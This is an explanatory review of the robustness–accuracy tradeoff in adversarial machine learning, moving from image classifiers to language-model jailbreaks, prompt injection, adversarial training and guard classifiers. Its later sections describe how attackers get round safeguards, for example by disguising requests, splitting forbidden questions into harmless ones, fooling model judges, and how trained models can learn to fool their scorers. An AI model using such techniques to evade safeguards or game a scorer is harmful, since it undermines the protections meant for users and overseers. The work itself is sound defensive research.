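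The three people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and each lost at least 21%. Assuming they would have correctly labelled all 7,371 images the network got right, their accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 is 85.31%.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed nothing clearly recognisable.

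This weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that CIFAR-10 classes lie too far apart for an attacker to turn one into another. An altered picture of a horse can look like a deer without being close to any photograph of a deer in the dataset. Under the 8/255 convention, researchers assume that changes within that limit never make a picture look like a different class.

The close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau is weaker evidence than it looks. The sample was only three colleagues, who knew what the study was about. They also made mistakes on the unaltered pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. The reported averages imply that they would have lost three or four of the missing 9.5 points without any attack. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that 90.46% is also not a measure of human robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the attack targeted the network and not the people.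 An attack optimized against a person's visual system might lower accuracy much further.

Other experiments also suggest that adversarial images can mislead people. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' summary, Gamaleldin Elsayed and coauthors showed in 2018 that images made to fool ordinary networks also lower people's accuracy, but generally only when people see them briefly. In 2023, Guy Gaziv and coauthors used larger ImageNet pictures and small $\ell_2$ changes, and their images could mislead even people who had plenty of time. The effect was stronger when the attacked network had first been made robust.

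That last detail fits the CIFAR-10 study well. To fool a standard network, an attacker can use faint patterns people ignore. A robust network ignores many of them too, so the attacker has to change something people can see. As networks improve, a growing share of successful attacks may therefore visibly change the picture.

### Fixed cost, shrinking cost or flawed test

In 2018, the most robust CIFAR-10 network was 12.4 points less accurate on clean images than a standard model with 99.5% accuracy. By 2025, the most robust network was 3.7 points behind that same model, and robust accuracy had risen from 44% to 75%. Robustness on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't require losing anywhere near 12 points of clean accuracy, though it may still require a small loss. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the remaining gaps are too large to assume they will vanish.

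The tuning knob in TRADES offers a second way to look at the price. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 experiments, raising the weight on robustness from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 6.0. Wu and colleagues repeated the exercise with a transformer and 50 million synthetic images:

| Weight β | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
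| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Over this range, giving up clean accuracy adds almost no robustness, and above a weight of 3 both clean and robust accuracy fall. A tradeoff must still exist at much lower weights, since a weight of zero is ordinary training. But much of the clean accuracy that robust networks used to lose at the usual weights of 5 or 6 may have been lost without making them more robust.

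The flawed test explains less of the shortfall in robustness than the 90% ceiling might suggest. Without the 727 invalid images, the 2024 record network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Most of the network's errors were on attacked images that were still recognisable by the study's rule. There were 1,902 of these, or 19% of the test set.

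Clean accuracy is measured on unaltered images, so invalid images can't lower it directly, but they might do so through training. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the attacks used during training also produce invalid images. A network then has to learn, for example, that something that looks like a deer is a horse, which is unlikely to help it recognise real deer. Nobody knows how much this lowers clean accuracy, and hundreds of millions of training images are too many to check the labels by eye.

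## What counts as a solution

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues wanted a defence that stopped attacks without reducing a network's accuracy. Four years later, Zhang and colleagues called the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy a guiding principle for designing defences. Their own defence, TRADES, has a setting that controls how much accuracy to give up.

### From one number to two

Before 2018, researchers mostly judged a defence by how it did under attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that well over fifty recent papers followed much the same rules, with the error rate on attacked images as the standard, and sometimes the only, measure of success. At least eleven of the papers described defences that increased errors on unaltered images, so robustness without this loss of accuracy was still mostly a goal.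 Early in 2018, Athalye and colleagues gave an example of a complete claim for a defence, which was 90% accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 when the attacker has full access to the network. The example is precise but leaves out accuracy on unaltered images.

A year later Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, asked researchers to report clean accuracy as well, since a less accurate model may not be worth using where attacks are rare. Croce and Hein listed both numbers for every model they retested. Croce and colleagues then required both in RobustBench, which also fixes the perturbation budget for each dataset and marks entries trained on extra data. Mądry and colleagues had already reported both accuracies in 2017, however, and RobustBench still ranks models by robust accuracy alone.

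With two numbers there is usually no single best model, so somebody has to choose. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a chart that makes the choice depend on how often an attacker is present. If a share $q$ of inputs come from an attacker, then

$$\text{expected accuracy} = (1-q)\cdot\text{clean accuracy} + q\cdot\text{robust accuracy}$$

A defence that loses $a$ points of clean accuracy and gains $b$ points of robust accuracy is worth using when $q$ is above $a/(a+b)$. The threshold for one defence on the chart was 7.1%, but the attack had only ten steps, so the true threshold is probably higher. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost 7.9 points and gained about 46, so its threshold is about 15%. The threshold for the record network of 2025, compared with the best standard model, is about 5%.

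The formula requires the accuracy of an undefended model, which Bunzel wants researchers to report. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A spam filter that discards an important email does more harm than one that lets an advertisement through, so a designer would have to give the first error more weight.

### Attackers who ignore the budget

Both numbers are defined for a fixed perturbation budget. Gilmer and colleagues argued that real attackers have no reason to stay within it. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers who want to see the fight will tolerate the changes. A spammer can draw an image from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything.

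"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling example of a real product whose attacker would need to make changes that nobody could notice. The usual example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. But an attacker who knows nothing about machine learning could put a bag over the sign or knock it over. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

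In the simplest attack they describe, the attacker submits unmodified images and waits for a mistake. Mądry and colleagues' defence makes this attack easier, because their robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies more than twice as many of these images as the undefended one.

They also attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken within its budget of 0.3 (on a scale where black to white is 1). They left each digit and the pixels close to it alone and changed the rest of the image freely. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy was 0%. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and it took a median of six tries to cause a mistake. Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness only up to 0.3, so neither result contradicts them. But robustness within that budget is of little help to a defender who has to recognise the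 digit whatever surrounds it.

According to the paper, which Ian Goodfellow co-wrote, he, Shlens and Szegedy had meant small-norm perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution would carry over to harder problems. The best solutions turned out to involve training directly on the toy problem, and they did not seem to carry over.

But Goodfellow disagreed with his coauthors about lost accuracy. They thought a defence that raises the ordinary error rate should be presumed to make a system less secure. He replied that security depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error. The one-step attack reaches an extremely small set of inputs, yet it reliably fools most undefended networks. If he is right, giving up some clean accuracy can still make a system safer.

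### Networks that miss real changes

Robustness at a large enough budget can also make a network worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who changes a picture until people give it a new label, while the network keeps the old one. Suppose a change of size 0.35 turns a particular 3 into a 5. A network that is perfectly robust to changes of up to 0.4 must wrongly call the result a 3.

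To make such images, they took an MNIST test digit and found the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the test digit as far towards it as the budget permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

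| Attack | Share of images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| Automatic, budget 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, budget 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic, budget 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, budget 0.4 | 88% |

The researchers then checked how often networks agreed with people on the images people had relabelled. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed on 33% of them and a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. At 0.4, the undefended network agreed on 51%, while a defence known for withstanding attacks of that size agreed on 8%. The samples are small, but every robust network did worse than the undefended one. When the researchers trained a series of networks at different budgets, agreement with people fell as the budget rose.

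One of the networks was mathematically proven to have at least 87% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.4. On all 100 automatic images, including those that people hadn't relabelled, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same, and on many of these images the answer should have changed.

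Such an insensitive network can do well on the ordinary test, according to Tramèr and colleagues, because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so crude measurements predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even after a change of 0.4 to every pixel, though it is presumably a poor guide for digits in general. These "overly robust" features are the opposite of the fragile ones that Ilyas and colleagues studied. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack made the networks agree with people more often, though those trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

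A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as the original task of classifying pictures. The measure would have to place every picture of a cat closer to other pictures of cats than to pictures of anything else. Anyone who had it could classify pictures perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example.

The budgets in this experiment are around ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and most photographs still show the same class after a change of that usual size. Bartoldson and colleagues found exceptions, attacked images that people misread. Tramèr and colleagues expected the problem to grow as networks for photographs became more robust, and noted that some researchers were already training CIFAR-10 networks at 32/255, which is enough to change an image's class.

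### Redefining the error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blamed the way adversarial training defines an error. Write $p(x)$ for the true probabilities of each label given image $x$, $f(x)$ for the network's probabilities, and $D$ for a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual robust error and their replacement, called SCORE, are

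$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(x),\, f(x')\big)\Big], \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(x'),\, f(x')\big)\Big]$$

where $x'$ is any permitted variant of $x$. Suppose a handwritten digit is a 7 with probability 95%, and a permitted change makes it look more like a 1, so that the probability falls to 70%. The usual error penalizes the network unless it still answers 95%. SCORE asks it for 70%.

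A network that output the true probabilities for every input would have a SCORE of zero, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. Defining robustness this way removes its conflict with accuracy, much as Suggala and colleagues did by making a person the judge of what counts as an error.

Nobody knows $p(x')$ for real photographs, so training can't minimize SCORE directly. If $D$ obeys the triangle inequality, however, the two errors can't be far apart:

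$$\big|R_{\text{usual}} - C\big| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

The constant $C$ measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. Lowering the usual error also lowers SCORE at first. Once the usual error falls below $C$, the network is smoother than the true probabilities, and lowering the error further must raise SCORE. Pang and colleagues saw this happen at about the predicted point in a one-dimensional example, and they suggest it as a reason adversarially trained networks overfit.

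In practice, their method replaces the usual measure of difference, KL divergence, with squared error. On CIFAR-10 with a million synthetic images, a wide network reached 88.61% clean and 61.04% robust accuracy, up from 85.97% and 60.73% under an earlier method. Most of the gain in clean accuracy seems to come from a lower TRADES weight, β. Lowering β from 6 to 3 under the new loss raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and hardly changed robust accuracy.

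Pang and colleagues also kept the ordinary test. They assumed, as nearly everyone does, that the most likely label never changes within the budget, and in that case both definitions count the same answers as wrong. So the redefinition changed how they trained networks but not the goal. They acknowledge that a tradeoff remains in practice when data are limited.

### Why researchers keep the budget

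Defenders of the fixed budget usually concede most of these complaints. Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but they value it because it makes claims testable. If a researcher says only that a network resists "small" or "natural-looking" changes, critics will find the claim either impossible or trivial to refute. If the claim is 60% accuracy at 8/255, they can refute it by finding an attack within that budget that lowers accuracy below 60%. A successful attack at a larger budget may be useful to know about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

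They also argue that a network that fails the test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, although passing doesn't make it safe from them. A search for the worst case can also catch faults that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a test on a million of them has less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

This is a good argument for a small budget used as a screening test. It gives much less support to raising the score, or the budget, indefinitely. "Necessary but not sufficient", as Croce and colleagues describe robustness of this kind, holds only while every permitted change preserves the label. On MNIST at 0.4 that condition fails, and a higher score there can mean a worse network. (Carlini himself co-wrote both the defence of the budget and the MNIST study, so the two positions are evidently compatible.)

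Gilmer and colleagues prefer tests on kinds of change that developers withheld from training, such as unfamiliar backgrounds or distortions. These tests are easier to run honestly because they don't depend on finding the worst case, but for the same reason they are weaker evidence of how a model would perform against a determined attacker.

### Combining two networks

A developer may not need one network that is both robust and accurate. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine a standard network with a robust one and train neither. They note that companies rarely deploy robust models, because users don't want to give up accuracy. The combined probability of class $i$ is

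$$(1-\alpha)\, g_i(x) + \alpha\, h_i(x)$$

where $g$ is the standard network, $h$ is the robust one and α is at least one half. The standard network puts all its weight on its first choice. With α at 0.8, the robust network gets its way whenever its first choice leads its second by more than 0.25, and otherwise the standard network can overrule it.

This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. On an ordinary image that is difficult for the robust network, the standard network is usually right. On an attacked image, the standard network is confidently wrong, but the robust one is often confident enough to determine the combined prediction. Bai and colleagues strengthen this pattern by transforming the robust network's scores with a formula that has three adjustable numbers. Attacking 1,000 CIFAR-100 images takes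 about an hour, and searching 512 combinations of the three numbers then takes seconds on a laptop.

On CIFAR-100, the combination's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust model, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. On CIFAR-10, it reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, and the user can trade one for the other without retraining. The design blocks ordinary gradients, which is a bad sign in a defence, but Bai and colleagues built attacks to get around the blocking. Wu and colleagues' single transformer has since done better on both measures.

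Mathematically, the combination is still one classifier, so a conflict in the data between accuracy and robustness would limit it as much as any other. The gain in clean accuracy therefore suggests that adversarial training had been giving up more of it than the data required. The combination is no more robust, because under attack it still depends on the robust network.

### Refusals and proofs

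A network can also decline to classify an image, which does less harm than a confident mistake if a person or a backup system can take over. A network that refuses every image is never fooled, so Carlini and colleagues ask developers of such defences to show how clean accuracy changes as the rule for refusing gets stricter. These defences lose accuracy by refusing ordinary images. They must also recognise attacked images, and the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested failed to do so against attackers who knew about them. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can also try to trigger refusals.

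Certified defences lose more accuracy but come with a proof of robustness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites DensePure, a leading certified method of 2022. DensePure guaranteed correct answers on 77.8% of ImageNet pictures at a small $\ell_2$ budget and on 54.6% at a budget three times as large. Its clean accuracy was 84%, which ordinary networks had reached in 2018, compared with 91.0% for the best standard model. No later attack can lower a certified score within the stated budget. A developer tired of seeing defences break may accept the loss of seven points of clean accuracy for that guarantee, provided the budget contains only changes that should not affect the correct answer.

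### Tolerating vulnerable models

The FAR.AI essay counts adversarial robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This safety standard mentions neither accuracy nor a budget. It allows for attackers who can permanently trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade, or temporarily divert most of its resources, as long as the damage is bounded and the attackers eventually run out of tricks.

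The essay's main concern is AI systems that help train or check other AI systems. In a common method, one model scores another's answers, and training pushes the second model towards higher scores. If some answers fool the scoring model, training will reward the second model for finding them, even without an outside attacker. The essay rates this risk as high for methods that train on a learned score, and lower for methods that train a model to imitate people, because imitation training doesn't reward fooling a scorer.

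FAR.AI therefore prefers alignment methods that still work when some of the models can be fooled. Its reasons are partly practical, since a great deal of research on adversarial robustness had made only modest progress, while few people were working on fault tolerance. FAR.AI admits in the essay that the approach needs more work before anyone can rely on it.

This standard is looser than a benchmark because it permits countless small errors, but it is also stricter because it doesn't limit what an attacker may try. It is much harder to test, since an attack can show that a system fails but no score can rule out every practical way to cause a catastrophe.

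The views also disagree about what would settle the matter:

| View | Cause of the problem | Accepted solution | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect of training | Ordinary training doesn't reward robustness | A repair with almost no loss of clean accuracy | Attacks designed for the defence, plus clean accuracy |
| Forced choice (Tsipras and colleagues) | The most accurate classifier needs patterns that an attacker can reverse | The best available frontier and a deliberate choice of a point on it | Whether a gap in clean accuracy remains however much data and computing power go in |
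| Predictive fragile features | Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label | Training that specifies which patterns a network may use | Whether new networks can still learn real classes from relabelled perturbations |
| Limits of data, size or method (Yang and colleagues) | Too few images, too small a network or poor training | One network that is both accurate and robust | Whether the gap closes as data, size and methods improve |
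| Storage inside the network | Overlapping features interfere with one another | A network with less interference | Robust accuracy as overlap falls, with the same data and clean accuracy |
| Wrong target (Gilmer and colleagues; Tramèr and colleagues) | The budget doesn't match real attackers or human judgement | A network that ignores harmless changes and notices real ones | Realistic attacks, unfamiliar kinds of change and labels from people |
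| Fault tolerance (*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*) | Other systems depend on models that can be fooled | No practical route to catastrophe, even when a model fails | Determined attacks on the whole system |

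## Whether language models pay the same price

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy don't carry over directly to language models, which lack an image classifier's single task and fixed list of answers. The attacks also have different aims from those on image classifiers. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives harmful help it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

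For language models, the nearest equivalent of robust accuracy is the share of attacks that fail. Clean accuracy has several counterparts, because a defence can make a model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), do worse at ordinary tasks or use more computing power. A model that refused every request would be safe but useless, so the open question is how much usefulness a model must lose to become hard to attack.

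### Where the comparison breaks down

PGD can change a pixel's red value from 120 to 122, but an attack on text cannot change a word by a similarly small amount. Gradient-based search therefore works much less well on text, and people still find stronger attacks by hand than algorithms do, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Measured robustness is only an upper bound on true robustness even for images, and the bound is probably looser for language models.

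There is no agreed formula for measuring harm. Anyone can check whether a network mislabeled a photo of a cat, but judging whether an answer would help someone poison another person takes expertise. Researchers usually use another language model to make that judgment.

Text also has no natural perturbation budget. For images, the budget is supposed to guarantee that the right answer stays the same, but in text a few added words can change the right answer. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a request for bomb-making instructions followed by "Do not answer this", which a reader could reasonably call harmless. Yet a long role-play can leave a harmful request just as harmful. Most researchers therefore let the attacker write anything.

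### Training a model against attacks

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, adapted Mądry and colleagues' min–max objective to jailbreaks:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

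In the first part, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a harmful answer and $y_{\text{refusal}}$ a refusal. Because words are discrete, the attack applies the change δ to the numbers that represent them inside the model. It limits the number of attack steps but not the size of δ. The attack makes the harmful answer more likely, and training then makes the refusal more likely. The second part uses ordinary conversations and penalizes the model for drifting away from its original behaviour $p_{\theta_0}$. Its weight λ controls the tradeoff as in TRADES, but here a higher value protects usefulness instead of robustness.

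Earlier methods of this kind used a fixed list of harmful requests. Hu and colleagues instead started from harmful answers and used a second language model to generate requests likely to produce them. They kept the 16 most effective of 1,000 requests for each kind of harm. They called this method DAT and compared it with CAT, which has the same objective but uses a fixed list.

| Model | Harmful requests answered under at least one of five attacks | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Score on MMLU |
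|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama3-8B, DAT | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 93% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 18% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly moved, although the Qwen model trained with DAT lost 3.5 and 4.6 points on two tests of science questions. Most of the loss was over-refusal. XSTest consists of requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a computer process, so a 20-point fall there overstates the effect on everyday use.

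In the two Llama rows, DAT blocked 52 percentage points more of the attacks than CAT with no extra over-refusal. Raising the number of generated requests per kind of harm from 1 to 16 also cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed near 40%. Synthetic images had a similar effect on CIFAR-10, and Hu and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues' work on how many examples robustness requires.

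They also adjusted λ and the number of attack steps to produce versions that complied almost as often as the original model. These were about as robust to the strongest attack as models from earlier methods, but that robustness was low. The earlier adversarially trained Llama models withstood the attack only 6% to 23% of the time.

The loss can be much larger for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports results on 97 tasks with no attack present. One small model, Qwen3-4B, completed 60 of them before adversarial training and between 48 and 59 afterwards. Another, Llama-8B, completed 39 before and between 15 and 29 afterwards. Training the models to imitate example responses always reduced the number of completed tasks more than reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for completing the user's task. In the best case, reinforcement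 learning reduced the number by one.

A defence can have this effect without any training. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), a defensive instruction in the prompt made all ten tested search agents harder to mislead with planted web pages but less useful.

### Robust text classifiers that lost no accuracy

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the closest match to the image experiments in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models into classifiers for six tasks, such as detecting spam or telling which of two words is longer. Each task has definite right answers, so clean accuracy means the same thing as it does for images. The attacks add a short string of nonsense to the input. In the main case, the string is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

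In each round of adversarial training, they generated 200 new attacked examples and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean text. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds, and more training brought it below 5%. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose, with no loss comparable to the one Mądry and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10.

A likely reason is that the attacker can only add text and, unlike the attacker in Tsipras and colleagues' dataset, can't reverse the features that an accurate classifier uses. The whole email is still there, so a classifier can be robust by learning to ignore the nonsense after it. An attacker who could reword the email might force a real loss of accuracy. The robustness was also narrow, since models trained against strings at the end of the text gained little reliable protection against strings at the beginning.

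*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that models that search for documents, rank them or score another model's answers can also become more robust without becoming less effective. However, training against swapped words often gave little protection against inserted passages, and sometimes made the models more vulnerable to them. For models that write answers, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that robustness improved and usefulness was generally preserved, but that adversarial training can increase over-refusal if nobody checks for it.

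### Guards outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Both are trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system is meant to block universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field.

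Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable.

Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, recalibrated the classifiers and based them on a smaller model. With rules covering only chemical weapons, the new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. These widely quoted increases in refusals and computation were measured on a different system from the one that withstood the human attackers.

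A better comparison uses the prototype's broader rules with the improved methods. That version refused about 1.74% of traffic instead of 44%, and it also blocked more of the attackers' queries in a sample. The attackers had aimed those queries at the prototype, so this test favors the newer version. Still, robustness probably required only a small part of the original 44% refusal rate.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got a model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

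| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

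The second design classifies the answer together with the request, which makes coded language much easier to catch. The last design starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to values that the guarded model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. This works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

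From the first row to the last, robustness improved while the refusal rate and the computation required fell. The evidence for the fall in computation is strong, though some of it came from newer underlying models and better engineering. The evidence for robustness is weaker. If the first and last designs were equally vulnerable, the vulnerabilities found would split at least as favourably as 13 to 1 about 15% of the time, given the number of queries. Pooling the three newer designs gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and brings that chance below 5%, but the guarded models, questions and rewards also changed between designs. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

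The refusal rates are low partly because the guard covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most users never ask about anything close to them. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in wrong refusals on chemistry questions, so a chemist may be wrongly refused much more often than the average user.

Unlike in the image experiments, attackers also lose something, because disguising a question and its answer makes the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions at 74.2% normally, but at 32.3% and 49% under two such disguises.

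### Larger models and longer reasoning

Increasing a model's size alone doesn't reliably make it more robust. On film reviews, Howe and colleagues' attack fooled their smallest model almost every time and their largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger models needed fewer examples in adversarial training, but more computing power overall. At any model size, if attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attack succeeded more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so if the trend continues, the defender might have the advantage with very large models.

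Longer reasoning looks more promising. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason before answering. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker could write almost anything. As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, without any adversarial training. Longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary performance, so its only drawback is the extra computing power and time it requires.

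That result applies to tasks with unambiguous rules. On requests for harmful help, attackers kept finding wordings for which an answer didn't clearly break the policy. More reasoning didn't stop them, because it can help a model apply a clear rule but can't determine what an unclear rule was meant to cover.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same division in 12 open models. They raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%, and from keeping a secret 60% of the time to about 80%. Raising the limit brought no clear gain on harmful requests.

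They also found that the benefit reverses if an attacker can read the reasoning. If each token has a probability $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one leak in $L$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000 (an invented figure), the chance is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, the share of injection attempts that left no trace in one model's reasoning fell from about 90% to under 20%. A trace can be harmless, since the final answer may still be fine. It matters more when the reasoning contains a secret or the model uses tools while it reasons.

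The benefit of extra reasoning may also depend on other defences. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training.

### The case that the problem has become harder

Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, argue that the whole field has moved to problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may produce little. (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached similar conclusions independently.)

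Defences are harder to build for language models because nobody can state exactly what attacks they must withstand. A mathematical proof of robustness requires a defined set of permitted changes to the input. Without that set, developers train against known attacks or add filters, but cannot say how much security they have gained.

Using language models as judges makes evaluation less reliable. A judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is worthless. An attack can also fool the judge along with the model. A defence could even use the same judge to block every answer it would count as a successful attack, which would guarantee a perfect score. Loss of usefulness is just as hard to measure, because no single test covers everything people do with a language model. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat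 the test.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their own argument. One is that the field has stopped studying toy problems and started on real ones. Another is that jailbreaks are an easier problem in one respect, since an image classifier must still recognise real guacamole, whereas a language model should never explain how to build a bomb. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless ones. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this shows progress on average but hardly any in the worst case.

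The later classifier results are the best evidence against that last point, because skilled testers looked for the worst case and succeeded less often. But the results only partly answer the argument, because Anthropic ran the tests on its own closed system and withheld some details for security, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Howe and colleagues made the opposite compromise by studying classifiers on tasks that matter less but have clear definitions and repeatable measurements. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they are aiming for practical security or scientific understanding, and choose well-defined problems for the latter.

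### Whether text contains non-robust features

Nobody appears to have shown that language models have an equivalent of non-robust features. To adapt the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues to text, researchers would train a new language model on text linked to its labels only by adversarial changes, then test whether the model had learned the real task.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Unleashing the Unseen*, taking their idea from the image work. They searched for strings that make a model answer harmless questions in a particular style. A string that produced point-by-point answers also weakened refusals in both of the main models tested, while one that produced verse weakened them in only one. They also found that some jailbreak strings give harmless answers a recognisable style, such as computer code, though others had no visible effect on style. So some of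 these strings carry a pattern that the model uses, but the experiments don't show that the pattern predicts correct answers or that a new model could learn a task from it.

Hu and colleagues distinguish harmful prompts that work on many models, presumably because the models learned from much the same text, from those that exploit one model's quirks. This resembles the distinction between shared patterns and the bugs of a single network. At equal levels of compliance, training on the prompts most likely to draw out a harmful answer gave 78% robustness to their strongest attack, while training on the least likely gave 39%. But prompts that work on many models can be ordinary sentences, such as a request in the past tense. People can read them, so they aren't hidden patterns in the sense Ilyas and colleagues meant.

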